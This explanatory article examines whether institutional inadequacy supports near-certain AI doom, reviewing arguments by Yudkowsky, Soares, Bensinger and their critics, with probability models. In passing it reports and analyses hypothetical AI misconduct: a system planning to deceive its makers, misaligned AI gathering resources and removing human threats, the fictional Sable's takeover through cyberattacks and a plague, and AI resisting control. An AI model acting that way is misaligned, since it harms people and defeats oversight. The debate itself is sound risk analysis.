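# Civilizational inadequacy as a premise in the case for near-certain AI doom

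## What does it mean to call a civilization inadequate?

Civilizational inadequacy is the idea that a society can leave large, visible problems unsolved for years even though some of its members know the remedy and most would welcome it. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain when this does and does not happen, with examples mostly from medicine, science and central banking. He also uses the idea to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will almost certainly kill everyone, partly because governments, companies and scientific institutions will not take enough care to prevent it.

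The other part of that argument is technical and concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise undetected. Developers create a modern system by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, conclude in the book that a system trained to be helpful may end up with goals that nobody chose, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. If the system is far more capable than any human, they expect the mistake to be discovered only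 when nobody can correct it.

A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The number means little unless the person specifies the outcome, the time frame and any conditions. For example, the *Los Angeles Times* column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century.

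Some people doubt that such figures are useful. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) notes that the term is suddenly mainstream and mocks it as a made-up number. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues more formally that no validated model or method supports the estimates. That objection applies to confident low figures as well as high ones. Readers can still examine the reasons behind a figure, which explain why one person's p(doom) is 10 percent and another's is 99 percent.

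Near-certain doom, meaning an estimate above 90 percent, is a minority position even among people who worry about AI. The best-known organization associated with it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. A few people outside MIRI, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, have also given figures above 90 percent. Others at MIRI share the outlook but don't always give a number. Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* in September 2026 that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. This claim is conditional, so someone who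 expects governments to forbid such a machine could fully agree with it and still have a low p(doom).

The case for near-certain doom needs two premises. The technical premise is that aligning superhuman AI is very hard, whoever attempts it. The inadequacy premise is that governments, companies and scientific institutions will predictably fail to do what survival requires, whether that means solving alignment or not building the AI. Yudkowsky combined the two in an April 2022 sentence, quoted by Kraus, which says that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Either premise can be true without the other. Even a careless society survives if alignment is easy, and a careful one may survive a hard problem by taking its time or by not building the AI.

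### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Anyone who calls an institution inadequate has to answer an old puzzle from economics. If the failure is so obvious, why has nobody already fixed it and collected the reward? Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) of *Inadequate Equilibria* illustrates the puzzle with science. Dozens of government bodies, private institutions and universities could do science in a better way if they wanted to, and none of them has. Calling science broken therefore sounds like claiming that a $20 bill has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week. Similarly, if health care were wasteful, an entrepreneur could get rich by opening a cheaper hospital.

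In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse. One is efficiency. Economists call a price efficient when an observer cannot predict, on average, which way it will move. An efficient price may still turn out to be badly wrong. But professional traders have already thought of and acted on any reason you can think of for expecting Microsoft's shares to rise, so it gives you no advantage.

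A market is inexploitable when nobody can make money from its mistakes, even if many people can see them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only go up, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. If the houses were shares, the managers could borrow some, sell them at today's price and buy them back later for less, and their selling would push the price down. They cannot do this with houses, so they stay away while the buyers bid against one another until the price drives half of them out. The houses remain too expensive because the thousands of people who know it cannot profit from correcting the price. An underpriced house would sell quickly, because any investor could buy it. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect overpriced houses but not underpriced ones.

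Adequacy concerns results that people care about, and it is always judged at a particular rate. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if there is no obvious, unused way to do so at that price. If there is one, the system is inadequate at that rate, though it may be adequate at a less demanding one. The word therefore applies to some part of society and some task, and "civilization is inadequate" leaves out the task. For AI, the task would be to survive the arrival of superhuman systems, and the rate would be however much care, time and restraint that turns out to take.

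The members of an inadequate system usually compete as hard as share traders do, but for publications, prestige, votes or market share rather than the result an outsider wants. Yudkowsky says that such a system has no "free energy", meaning no spare money, attention or career reward for a newcomer who merely does the job better. In a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, he describes people who overlook this and expect to win by improving the one thing they care about, though they usually fail. He says there that the analysis is meant to break blind trust in institutions, but it is equally a warning to would-be reformers.

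### Why a system stays broken

Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups and illustrates them with a case from American hospitals. Some infants cannot digest food, and doctors feed them through a vein. From 1961 the fat in the standard mixture came from soybean oil. According to a popular health book Yudkowsky quotes, a trial among infants who already had liver damage found that 12 of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant, while 3 of the 42 who received fish oil died and 1 needed a transplant. In 2012 only one hospital in the United States could supply the fish-oil formula, and as late as 2016 a doctor elsewhere had to apply for a special permit after the damage had begun. Some caution was defensible because the evidence was a few dozen small studies, but the failure to run a large study that would have settled the matter still needs explaining.

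A civilization can be inadequate partly because the people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. A scientist who spent years confirming someone else's finding would get little credit, because prestigious journals publish discoveries and universities hire on publications. Hospitals mostly did not publish how their patients fared, so those with worse results did not lose patients to those with better ones. In AI, the executives and investors who choose how fast to build a stronger system profit from speed, while a catastrophe would harm both them and eight billion people who had no say.

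Knowledge can also exist without reaching the people who make decisions. Economists explain this with used cars. A seller knows that his car is sound and worth $10,000, but a dishonest seller would say the same, so a wary buyer offers only $8,000. The honest seller refuses, the average car left on the market gets worse, and buyers become warier. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings work in much the same way. Someone who knows of a preventable harm to infants sounds like everyone else demanding attention for a cause, and a busy official cannot tell them apart. Similarly, when one expert is alarmed about AI and another is reassuring, a legislator who cannot check the technical arguments has no reliable way to tell who is right. Rob Bensinger, who manages research communications at MIRI, added in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that researchers who become worried often hide it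 from their colleagues for fear of sounding strange. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the range of mental work humans do.) If he is right, even the experts underestimate how many of their peers are worried.

Yudkowsky gives the most weight to bad equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation where no participant can do better by changing course alone. Some equilibria are worse for everyone than another equally stable arrangement, but moving to the better one is hard. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, had no way for buyers and sellers to rate each other. A rival site with ratings might suit everyone better, but whoever moved there first would find no one to trade with.

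His model of research funding illustrates why one well-placed person can often repair a system with one fault, but usually nobody can repair a system with two. Suppose that scientists pursue only citations, while funders care only about doing good. A cheap project that would save many lives but earn few citations will soon get done, because one scientist willing to sacrifice some citations can take it up and a funder will pay for it. Now suppose that scientists still pursue citations but funders pursue prestige. A public-spirited scientist finds no money, and a public-spirited funder who joins the system finds no qualified scientist. In AI, a company that slows down alone loses its lead to rivals, so all of them may keep racing even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

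### Three strengths of the claim

People who call institutions inadequate to the challenge of AI may mean any of three things, and which one they mean matters a great deal for p(doom).

People who call a civilization inadequate may mean that its institutions perform worse than they could. Hardly anyone denies this, and every textbook account of monopoly, pollution or lobbying gives examples. But the same institutions have run vaccination campaigns and airlines, so the claim alone supports no conclusion about extinction.

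People who call a civilization inadequate may mean that its institutions will fall short of what the alignment problem demands. This claim compares institutions with the problem, so it depends on how hard alignment is as much as on any fact about governments or companies. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, mediocre institutions will be enough. Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting disaster, in MIRI's post, are mostly technical. In the eighth he makes this kind of comparison, writing that as of April 2023 neither the field of machine learning nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously. He immediately added that this was "obviously something we can change", and described the outlook as "extremely dire, but not hopeless". Because people can still correct this shortfall, pointing it out does not yet amount to predicting that institutions will fail.

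Or they may mean that one can confidently predict the shortfall, and only this reading supports a p(doom) above 90 percent. If institutions do what survival requires, humanity survives by definition, so the chance of doom cannot be higher than the chance that they fail to do it. Someone who gives them a 30 percent chance of succeeding cannot consistently hold a p(doom) above 70 percent, however hard she believes alignment to be, because even if alignment is unsolvable, humanity can survive by not building the AI.

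*Inadequate Equilibria* identifies where failure can persist, but it does not show that failure will occur there, and Yudkowsky did not quite claim that it does. He warned that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent an argument for the inadequacy of almost anything. He also wrote that competence at the Bank of Japan, his leading case of expert error, would not have surprised him, and that incompetence would not have surprised him much either. Bensinger likewise credits the book with making it "less mysterious" that the world could fail so badly at a new kind of problem, which is an explanation for a failure that someone has already observed.

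One of the problems Yudkowsky cited also eased while he was still citing it. Infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins once killed about 60,000 Americans a year, and a five-item checklist that included hand-washing cut these infections by half or more. For years he used hospitals' neglect of the checklist as a standard example of medical inadequacy. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent nationwide. The improvement was late and partial, and a great many people died in the meantime. Whether it is reassuring about AI depends on how many years there are to correct mistakes, and on whether anyone would survive a first failure to learn from it.

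Pessimists therefore need evidence about how societies behave under threat to support their confident forecast. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares assert that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus answers that such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own, and that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will sleepwalk towards superhuman AI through years of visible disruption. The podcaster Liron Shapira had the same disagreement with an audience member at a Berkeley conference in June 2026, recorded in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026). The audience member expected people to hear the warnings and act sanely. "I claim humanity is generally insane," Shapira replied. Yet a few weeks later, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he put his own estimate of the probability of doom at 50 percent.

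## Where does the premise enter the case for near-certain doom?

Pessimists seldom state the inadequacy premise on its own. Soares, Bensinger and Yudkowsky have each written out their reasons for expecting disaster, and each mixes forecasts about people with claims about machines, sometimes putting the forecasts under a technical heading.

### What has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world "in our lifetimes" above 90 percent, excluding deliberate misuse. Some acquaintances had thought he was predicting a long chain of unlikely events, but he replied that survival requires such a chain. He lists conditions that humanity must all meet to avoid disaster. This makes his argument disjunctive, meaning that it treats disaster as likely because any one of many failures would cause it.

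Soares grouped the conditions by where they apply: the world at large, alignment research, and the organisations that build AGI. He did not say which are technical and which are sociological, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Group | What has to go right | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Some use of an early, alignable AGI would prevent the world's destruction | Technical |
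| | A leading organisation knows of such a strategy and accepts it | Sociological |
| | A leading organisation has time to build, align and deploy its system | Mixed |
| | No government blunders in a way that prevents the rescue | Sociological |
| Technical alignment | Alignment researchers exist, and their work is central to how developers build AGI | Sociological |
| | They see every lethal problem early enough to solve it | Mixed |
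| | They work on the problems productively | Sociological |
| | Researchers can add to one another's work, or few steps must come in sequence, or there is a lot of time | Mixed |
| | Researchers do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying a misaligned one until they finish | Mixed |
| Inside the organisations | The first teams with AGI care about alignment in the right way | Sociological |
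| | The bureaucracy can tell real solutions from fake ones, under pressure | Mixed |
| | Staff can detect dangerous warning signs | Mixed |
| | The team does not split up and spread the technology | Sociological |
| | The team does not leak the technology | Sociological |
| | The team does not leak the underlying ideas beforehand | Sociological |

Only one condition, that a workable strategy exists, is mainly about machines. Even the group of conditions called technical alignment is largely about staffing, attention and time. Two of its five conditions concern whether the right people are doing the work productively and with enough influence. A third concerns whether they notice problems early, which depends on how hard the problems are to detect and how hard people look for them. In the remaining two, time can make up for technical difficulty. If alignment needs a long series of results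 that each depend on the previous one, hiring more researchers will not speed it up much, but a long delay would give them a chance to finish.

Whether a developer gets that time depends on other people. Soares thinks that either one organisation must be the only one able to build AGI for several years, or all the capable organisations must be cautious and avoid pressuring one another. Leaks can shorten the time. A developer with a large lead might have three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI, while one that has leaked its insights might have six months.

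However, counting the rows exaggerates how much of the argument is sociological. Most of the conditions about people are demanding only because Soares thinks alignment is hard. He also says some conditions can make up for others, so a good enough technical solution might remove the need for worldwide coordination. Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, which grew loosely out of a conversation with Soares, says survival depends on a sufficient combination of alignment research and two factors that are about people: safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers.

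Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, since a world able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He names one possibility that could defeat the whole argument: humanity might soon become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He doubts this, partly because of the response to Covid-19 and partly because so few researchers work on the problems he considers lethal. For the same reason, he calls it wishful thinking to rely on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger in time to act on it. The inadequacy premise therefore underlies most of his list. Soares gives some chance to other ways of escape, such as copying human brains into software before anyone builds AGI, but too little to bring his estimate of doom below 90 percent.

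### Would a misaligned AI win?

On the day Soares's post appeared, a commenter called titotal objected that humanity could fail on all fifteen conditions and still survive if the first misaligned systems were too weak to defeat it. Titotal wrote that Soares had treated an early rogue AI's victory as almost certain without even stating it as a premise. The commenter also complained that Soares conflated an AI doing things its developers do not want with an AI causing extinction, when the first can happen without the second.

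Bensinger replied the following week that human intelligence is a low bar. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. His main example was the board game Go. Professionals beat the best program for the last time about a year after a program first beat a human professional. The later AlphaGo Zero played against itself for roughly 72 hours and surpassed what people had learned in some 2,500 years of study. Bensinger called this a strong hint about science and engineering rather than a proof. He also guessed that the world already had more than enough computing power to run an AGI.

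The reply gives a reason for the missing premise, but Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. If an AI tried to take over the world, people could restrict what it can reach. Kraus lists some ways to do this: AI companies could guard their systems against theft, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. Whether the AI wins may therefore depend on whether people take precautions beforehand.

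Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap in ability between AI and people would make such precautions useless. Their 2025 book compares humanity's position to that of cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. If they are right, this step rests only on technical claims. But if the first dangerous systems are only moderately better than people, the outcome depends on how careful companies and laboratories have been, so the pessimist has to predict carelessness at this step too.

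### The breakthroughs that do not come

Seven of the ten reasons Bensinger gives in MIRI's 2023 post are wholly about machines. An AI that could do science as well as people would soon do it far better. Any plan for a superhumanly ambitious goal is likely to include gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. Present training methods are more likely to produce such plans than those a well-meaning human would make, because human decency depends on complicated mechanisms in the brain. Researchers do not know how to align such a system. They cannot read its reasoning or design its goals directly, and they have no clear path to abilities a safe project would need, such as checking that the system is thinking only about its assigned task.

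The other three reasons depend at least partly on what people do. Bensinger wrote that AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, which assumes that developers will keep trying to build it. He expected complex new software to fail in surprising ways, and more so if careful developers must outpace many careless competitors. His eighth reason is the only one entirely about society. He complains that few people take the danger seriously, and that most of those who do will not worry about a particular danger until an experiment has demonstrated it. He calls this a lethal method when the thing under study is smarter than the experimenter.

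Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, quotes and answers a criticism from the researcher Stefan Schubert. In a list of reasons to expect AI doom, Schubert counted nine about AI and one about society's response. He thought the list worked better as a warning than as a forecast. Someone issuing a warning hopes to provoke a response and can reasonably focus on the technology, but someone making a forecast also has to predict the response.

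Bensinger made that prediction a separate premise in May 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers had asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. The argument concerns AI with the basic ability to reason about all the hard sciences at a human level. It has five premises:

1. Absent alignment breakthroughs, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival as an end in itself.
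2. Absent alignment breakthroughs, they will not value it.
3. "Absent alignment breakthroughs or global coordination breakthroughs", developers will make early systems capable enough to kill all humans.
4. If both kinds of breakthrough are very unlikely to arrive before AGI does, then, given the other claims, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. Both kinds of breakthrough are very unlikely to arrive before AGI does.

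Bensinger named the last premise "Inadequacy". He expected the killing to happen within five years of some developer realising that it can build such a system within a year.

The third premise also contains a forecast about what people will do. Bensinger supports it by arguing that some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems, that many others will soon be able to, and that at least one will do so. He points out that competitors did not need ten years to match ChatGPT, and that plenty of people think alignment is silly. Global coordination could interrupt this sequence even without any progress on alignment.

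Bensinger defended the premise called Inadequacy less fully than the technical ones. He wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever published a centralised argument for it, because MIRI was more interested in changing the situation than in describing it. He only "weakly" predicted a complete absence of breakthroughs, but he noted that the conclusion, which is rated "very likely", does not require a complete absence. A treaty that delayed AGI by five years would be a breakthrough in coordination but might save nobody. The argument works better if "breakthrough" always means one large enough to prevent the disaster. Inadequacy then becomes the claim that no such breakthrough will arrive in time, and most of the disagreement between Bensinger and his critics is about that claim.

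Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, thought MIRI's case depended heavily on such forecasts about people. In a comment that Bensinger also quotes, he called the case "almost more about sociology than computer science/security", and said that it seems overconfident because sociology is hard to predict. Schubert similarly argued that whether there is doom depends on how society responds, and that nobody can be nearly certain of doom because nobody knows what that response will be.

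Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his largest reasons for hope, but he said his argument needed only weak claims about it, not detailed predictions. One such claim was that if fifty large AI companies had access to dangerous AGI, at least one would use it. He could accept that a frightened public might force a ban. The ban might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or "amazingly" 20, but he would still expect catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035.

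This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that alarm alone will be enough, since one can be unsure what a government will do and still be confident that it won't do something extremely demanding. But the answer works only if 20 more years would not be enough to solve alignment, which is a technical judgement. In MIRI's post, Bensinger says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned AGI was 200 years away, so the delay he thinks survival requires is somewhere between 20 and 200 years. A reader who thinks 20 years would probably be enough can accept his modest view of society and reach a much lower p(doom).

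### Why one careful company is not enough

Yudkowsky opened an April 2022 post by saying that humanity will not solve alignment, "or even try very hard". The post, which Kraus describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky also imagined a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who finds signs that a system may be planning to deceive its makers. In this scenario, the managers carry on because the evidence is uncertain, other projects are close behind, and nobody knows how to build a version that would not do the same.

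He also wrote there that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He offered this as a reason to think the difficulty was not mainly social or political, but he was also predicting how people would behave, namely that Facebook would go ahead and no government would stop it.

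Two months later, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 numbered reasons for expecting disaster. He writes that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so he does not claim that alignment is impossible. He also thinks ordinary science could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries. He thinks researchers will have neither, because there is a deadline and the first serious failure kills everyone.

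The lack of retries follows from Yudkowsky's technical claims about how powerful the AI would be. Other people create the deadline, because the specialised chips that AI runs on (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

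The deadline then makes the technical problem harder. A careful developer cannot settle for a weak, safe system, because someone else will build a strong one. Yudkowsky concludes that the careful developer must use its own AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example is destroying every GPU in the world, though he says he does not advocate it. An AI capable of that would be powerful enough to kill everyone, so its makers would have to align it on the first attempt. If governments could stop the other developers by law, nobody would need such an AI.

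Bensinger concedes that the difficulty of alignment arguably depends in part on claims about society, because society determines what the AI has to accomplish. The inadequacy premise therefore enters the case twice, as a reason to expect failure and as one reason the task is so hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, calls the rapid spread of the ability to build AGI "central to the doom claim". He argues that it turns a hard but perhaps solvable problem into one that is "all but impossible". He finds the assumption of rapid spread plausible but is "in no way confident in it".

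Most of Yudkowsky's points are about machines, but the last seven are about the people working on AI safety. He says that they choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise. He thinks a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier, and half of the people who went into string theory would have worked on alignment instead. He expects that many competent worlds would die anyway. His evidence that our world has no adequate plan is largely his own reading of the plans he has seen, so readers who doubt his technical judgement have little reason to accept his verdict on the field.

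### From "if built" to "will be built"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, as Kraus quotes it, that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This thesis leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence.

The unconditional probability of extinction by this route is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in this way multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. If the chance that everyone dies is 99 percent, the product is above 90 percent only if the chance of building is above about 91 percent. If the chance of building is 50 percent, this route contributes slightly less than 50 percent to p(doom), even for someone who is almost certain that the technology would kill everyone.

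Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". According to Kraus, they point out that some executives openly plan to build it and expect to profit, that companies could use AI to speed up AI research, and that no law of physics prevents it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* adds that businesses want "AI employees" able to act independently, and predicts that "If it can be done, it will be done." These are good reasons to think that superintelligence is possible and that companies will pursue it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether governments will let them continue.

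The case for near-certain doom also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If people built it in 200 years with a mature science of alignment, the prediction that it will arrive "at some point" would come true, but the book's thesis would not apply to that machine. A pessimist must therefore forecast that nobody will impose a lasting halt and that alignment research will not produce adequate methods before someone builds superintelligence.

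Yudkowsky made a forecast of this kind in September 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much different levels of government effort might help. Yudkowsky replied that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant amounts of time, but that nothing close to it would happen before the world ended. He later came to think less effort might be needed, because all advanced chips depend on a single supply chain and cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control them.

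The book's fictional account of a takeover makes further assumptions about people. Its AI, Sable, can solve one of the great open problems in mathematics by the end of its training. Yet Kraus notes that its developer does no real safety testing and that hundreds of businesses adopt it just as uncritically. In the story, no government has meaningful AI regulations. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI that capable.

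His objection weakens the story more than the thesis. The thesis covers careful developers as well as careless ones, so Yudkowsky and Soares could rewrite the story with diligent engineers and alert officials. That version would have to show how Sable defeats people who are looking for it, and it would depend more on the technical premise. The existing story makes the disaster easier to believe by having everyone behave badly.

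*The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its position, keeps the conditional form and adds that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. One commenter there objected that the argument assumes AI ability will rise very fast and so omits important steps. If AI stayed at roughly human level for two years before anything stronger appeared, a complete argument would have to cover what people would do in that time.

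MIRI's expectations about people have also changed since Yudkowsky's 2022 posts. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority. If a pessimist gives alignment research less chance of succeeding, their p(doom) depends more on whether governments can agree to halt development.

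## Do many ways to fail add up to near-certainty?

Soares's fifteen conditions can produce a very high estimate of doom even if each one is likely to be met. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all fifteen is 0.8 to the fifteenth power, or about 3.5 percent. That leaves a 96.5 percent chance of disaster. A disjunctive argument like this is attractive because the person making it doesn't need to know which failure will happen.

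Optimists can use the same arithmetic. If disaster requires a long series of steps, multiplying their probabilities makes disaster look unlikely. Both calculations depend on whether every step is necessary and whether the steps are independent.

### Small numbers from many stages

Yudkowsky named the optimist's version of the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six, and his chance of winning was 75 percent on prediction markets, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25 percent.

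A low estimate in August may still have been reasonable. Silver more likely erred in imagining the world in which Trump reached the fifth stage, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster had supposed. According to the entry, people also err by listing stages that turn out to be unnecessary and by favouring middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a lower estimate. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way at all.

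That goes too far, since multiplying probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have happened. But it is hard to do well, as Soares found when he tried it on his own beliefs. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he reviewed a 2021 report in which Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. Soares's own numbers for a three-stage version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His quick guesses for a six-stage version gave about 69 percent, though his opinions had not changed. He thought both results were too low.

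Disjunctive arguments have the opposite bias. Someone who gives six independent routes to an outcome a 50 percent chance each will conclude that the outcome is 98 percent likely. The blogger TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, observes that people seldom do this calculation openly. They say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit. TFD adds that a disjunctive argument goes wrong only if the person making it overestimates the chance of the individual routes.

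Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments really have many parts and others only seem to. The chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery, should be a product of several small numbers. Trump's six stages were different because being an effective campaigner would help him through all of them. Carlsmith recommended stating a shared factor like this as a premise and estimating its probability directly. For AI, he suggested that "general civilizational incompetence" might be one such factor. He thought the difficulty of alignment, by contrast, had little to do with how well society responds.

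### One cause behind many failures

Soares, writing as So8res, asked whether he was committing the reverse fallacy with his list of conditions. He conceded that the conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. He wrote that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

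A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much this concession matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is competent, in which case each step towards safety has a 90 percent chance of success. If the world is incompetent, each step has a 40 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which world this is would give any single step a 50 percent chance, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

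Now suppose there are five steps and all are gates, meaning conditions humanity must meet to survive. If the steps were independent, the chance of passing all five would be 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. With the shared cause, it is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or 12.6 percent, four times as high. Nearly all of that 12.6 percent comes from the competent world. If humanity had already passed four gates, its chance of passing the fifth would be 83 percent rather than 50 percent, which is the kind of adjustment Silver failed to make for Trump.

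Suppose instead that the five steps are safeguards, each able to prevent disaster by itself, so that disaster requires all five to fail. The chance of that is 3.1 percent if the safeguards are independent, but 0.2 × 0.1⁵ + 0.8 × 0.6⁵, or 6.2 percent, with the shared cause.

| Five steps, each with a 50 percent chance | Doom if independent | Doom with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (humanity must pass all five) | 96.9% | 87.4% |
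| Safeguards (one success is enough) | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Correlation between the steps lowers p(doom) if they are gates, which must all go right, and raises it if they are safeguards, any one of which is enough. But correlation matters much less here than which kind they are. With the shared cause, the same five steps at the same odds give a p(doom) of 87 percent as gates and 6 percent as safeguards.

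In this model, a near-certain pessimist must also be fairly sure that the world is incompetent. If *c* is the probability that the world is competent, the chance of passing all five gates is 0.590*c* + 0.010(1 − *c*). For doom to exceed 90 percent, this must be below 0.10, so *c* must be below about 0.15. Someone who gives competence a 20 percent chance would put doom slightly below 90 percent, even after granting that all five gates are necessary.

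More gates would relax that requirement. With fifteen, even a competent world with a 90 percent chance of passing each gate has only a 21 percent chance of passing them all. Doom would then exceed 90 percent even if the chance of competence were 48 percent. Soares's claim that a longer list cannot push survival below a certain level therefore holds only if a competent humanity would pass almost every gate. Otherwise, the high estimate of doom still depends in large part on the number of gates.

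Carlsmith questioned whether the conditions are gates. Soares had offered him an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent would give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that this result depends mostly on the claim that humanity needs all three, which is uncertain. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. In the five-step model, moderate doubt about whether every step is necessary is enough to rule out near-certainty. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance that the steps are gates and a 20 percent chance that they are safeguards gets a p(doom) of 71 percent.

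Soares gives competence a low probability partly because he doubts that a shock would improve matters: "you shake the world, and it winds up in some even stranger state". After the 2012 American election, he hoped that public discontent would produce more reasonable political parties, but the 2016 election was not the result he had hoped for. He also suspects that people trust whichever part of the problem they know least. Technical people see the disorder in their own field and assume that policy experts are handling their part well, while policy experts assume the same of technical people. If he is right, people who know only one field will underestimate how many things are going wrong at once.

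### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection for humanity, any one of which would be enough. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If powerful AI does arrive, humanity may survive through alignment, because the systems have no goal that leads them to destroy it, or through oversight, because people can detect and disable any that do have such a goal. "Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, far longer than the "in our lifetimes" of Soares's estimate.

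Cappelen and colleagues find reasons to doubt every layer. Their case against a technical plateau is that greater computing power has improved AI predictably and that AI may soon help to improve itself. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous. Critics reply that language models may run out of human text to learn from, or may need a fundamentally new design. Those obstacles could slow progress for decades, but are very unlikely to slow it for millennia.

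A ban would need governments to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. An AI accident might persuade them, but a small one probably would not, and a very large one is unlikely to happen. The accident would also have to be clearly an AI's fault, and not something developers could promise to prevent with a small fix.

Survival might require only a weak form of alignment, in which AI is indifferent to people. But even an indifferent AI might compete with people for energy and resist their control. Companies also want AI workers that will help them beat other companies, so if an AI flew off into space and left everyone alone, its makers would build one they could use.

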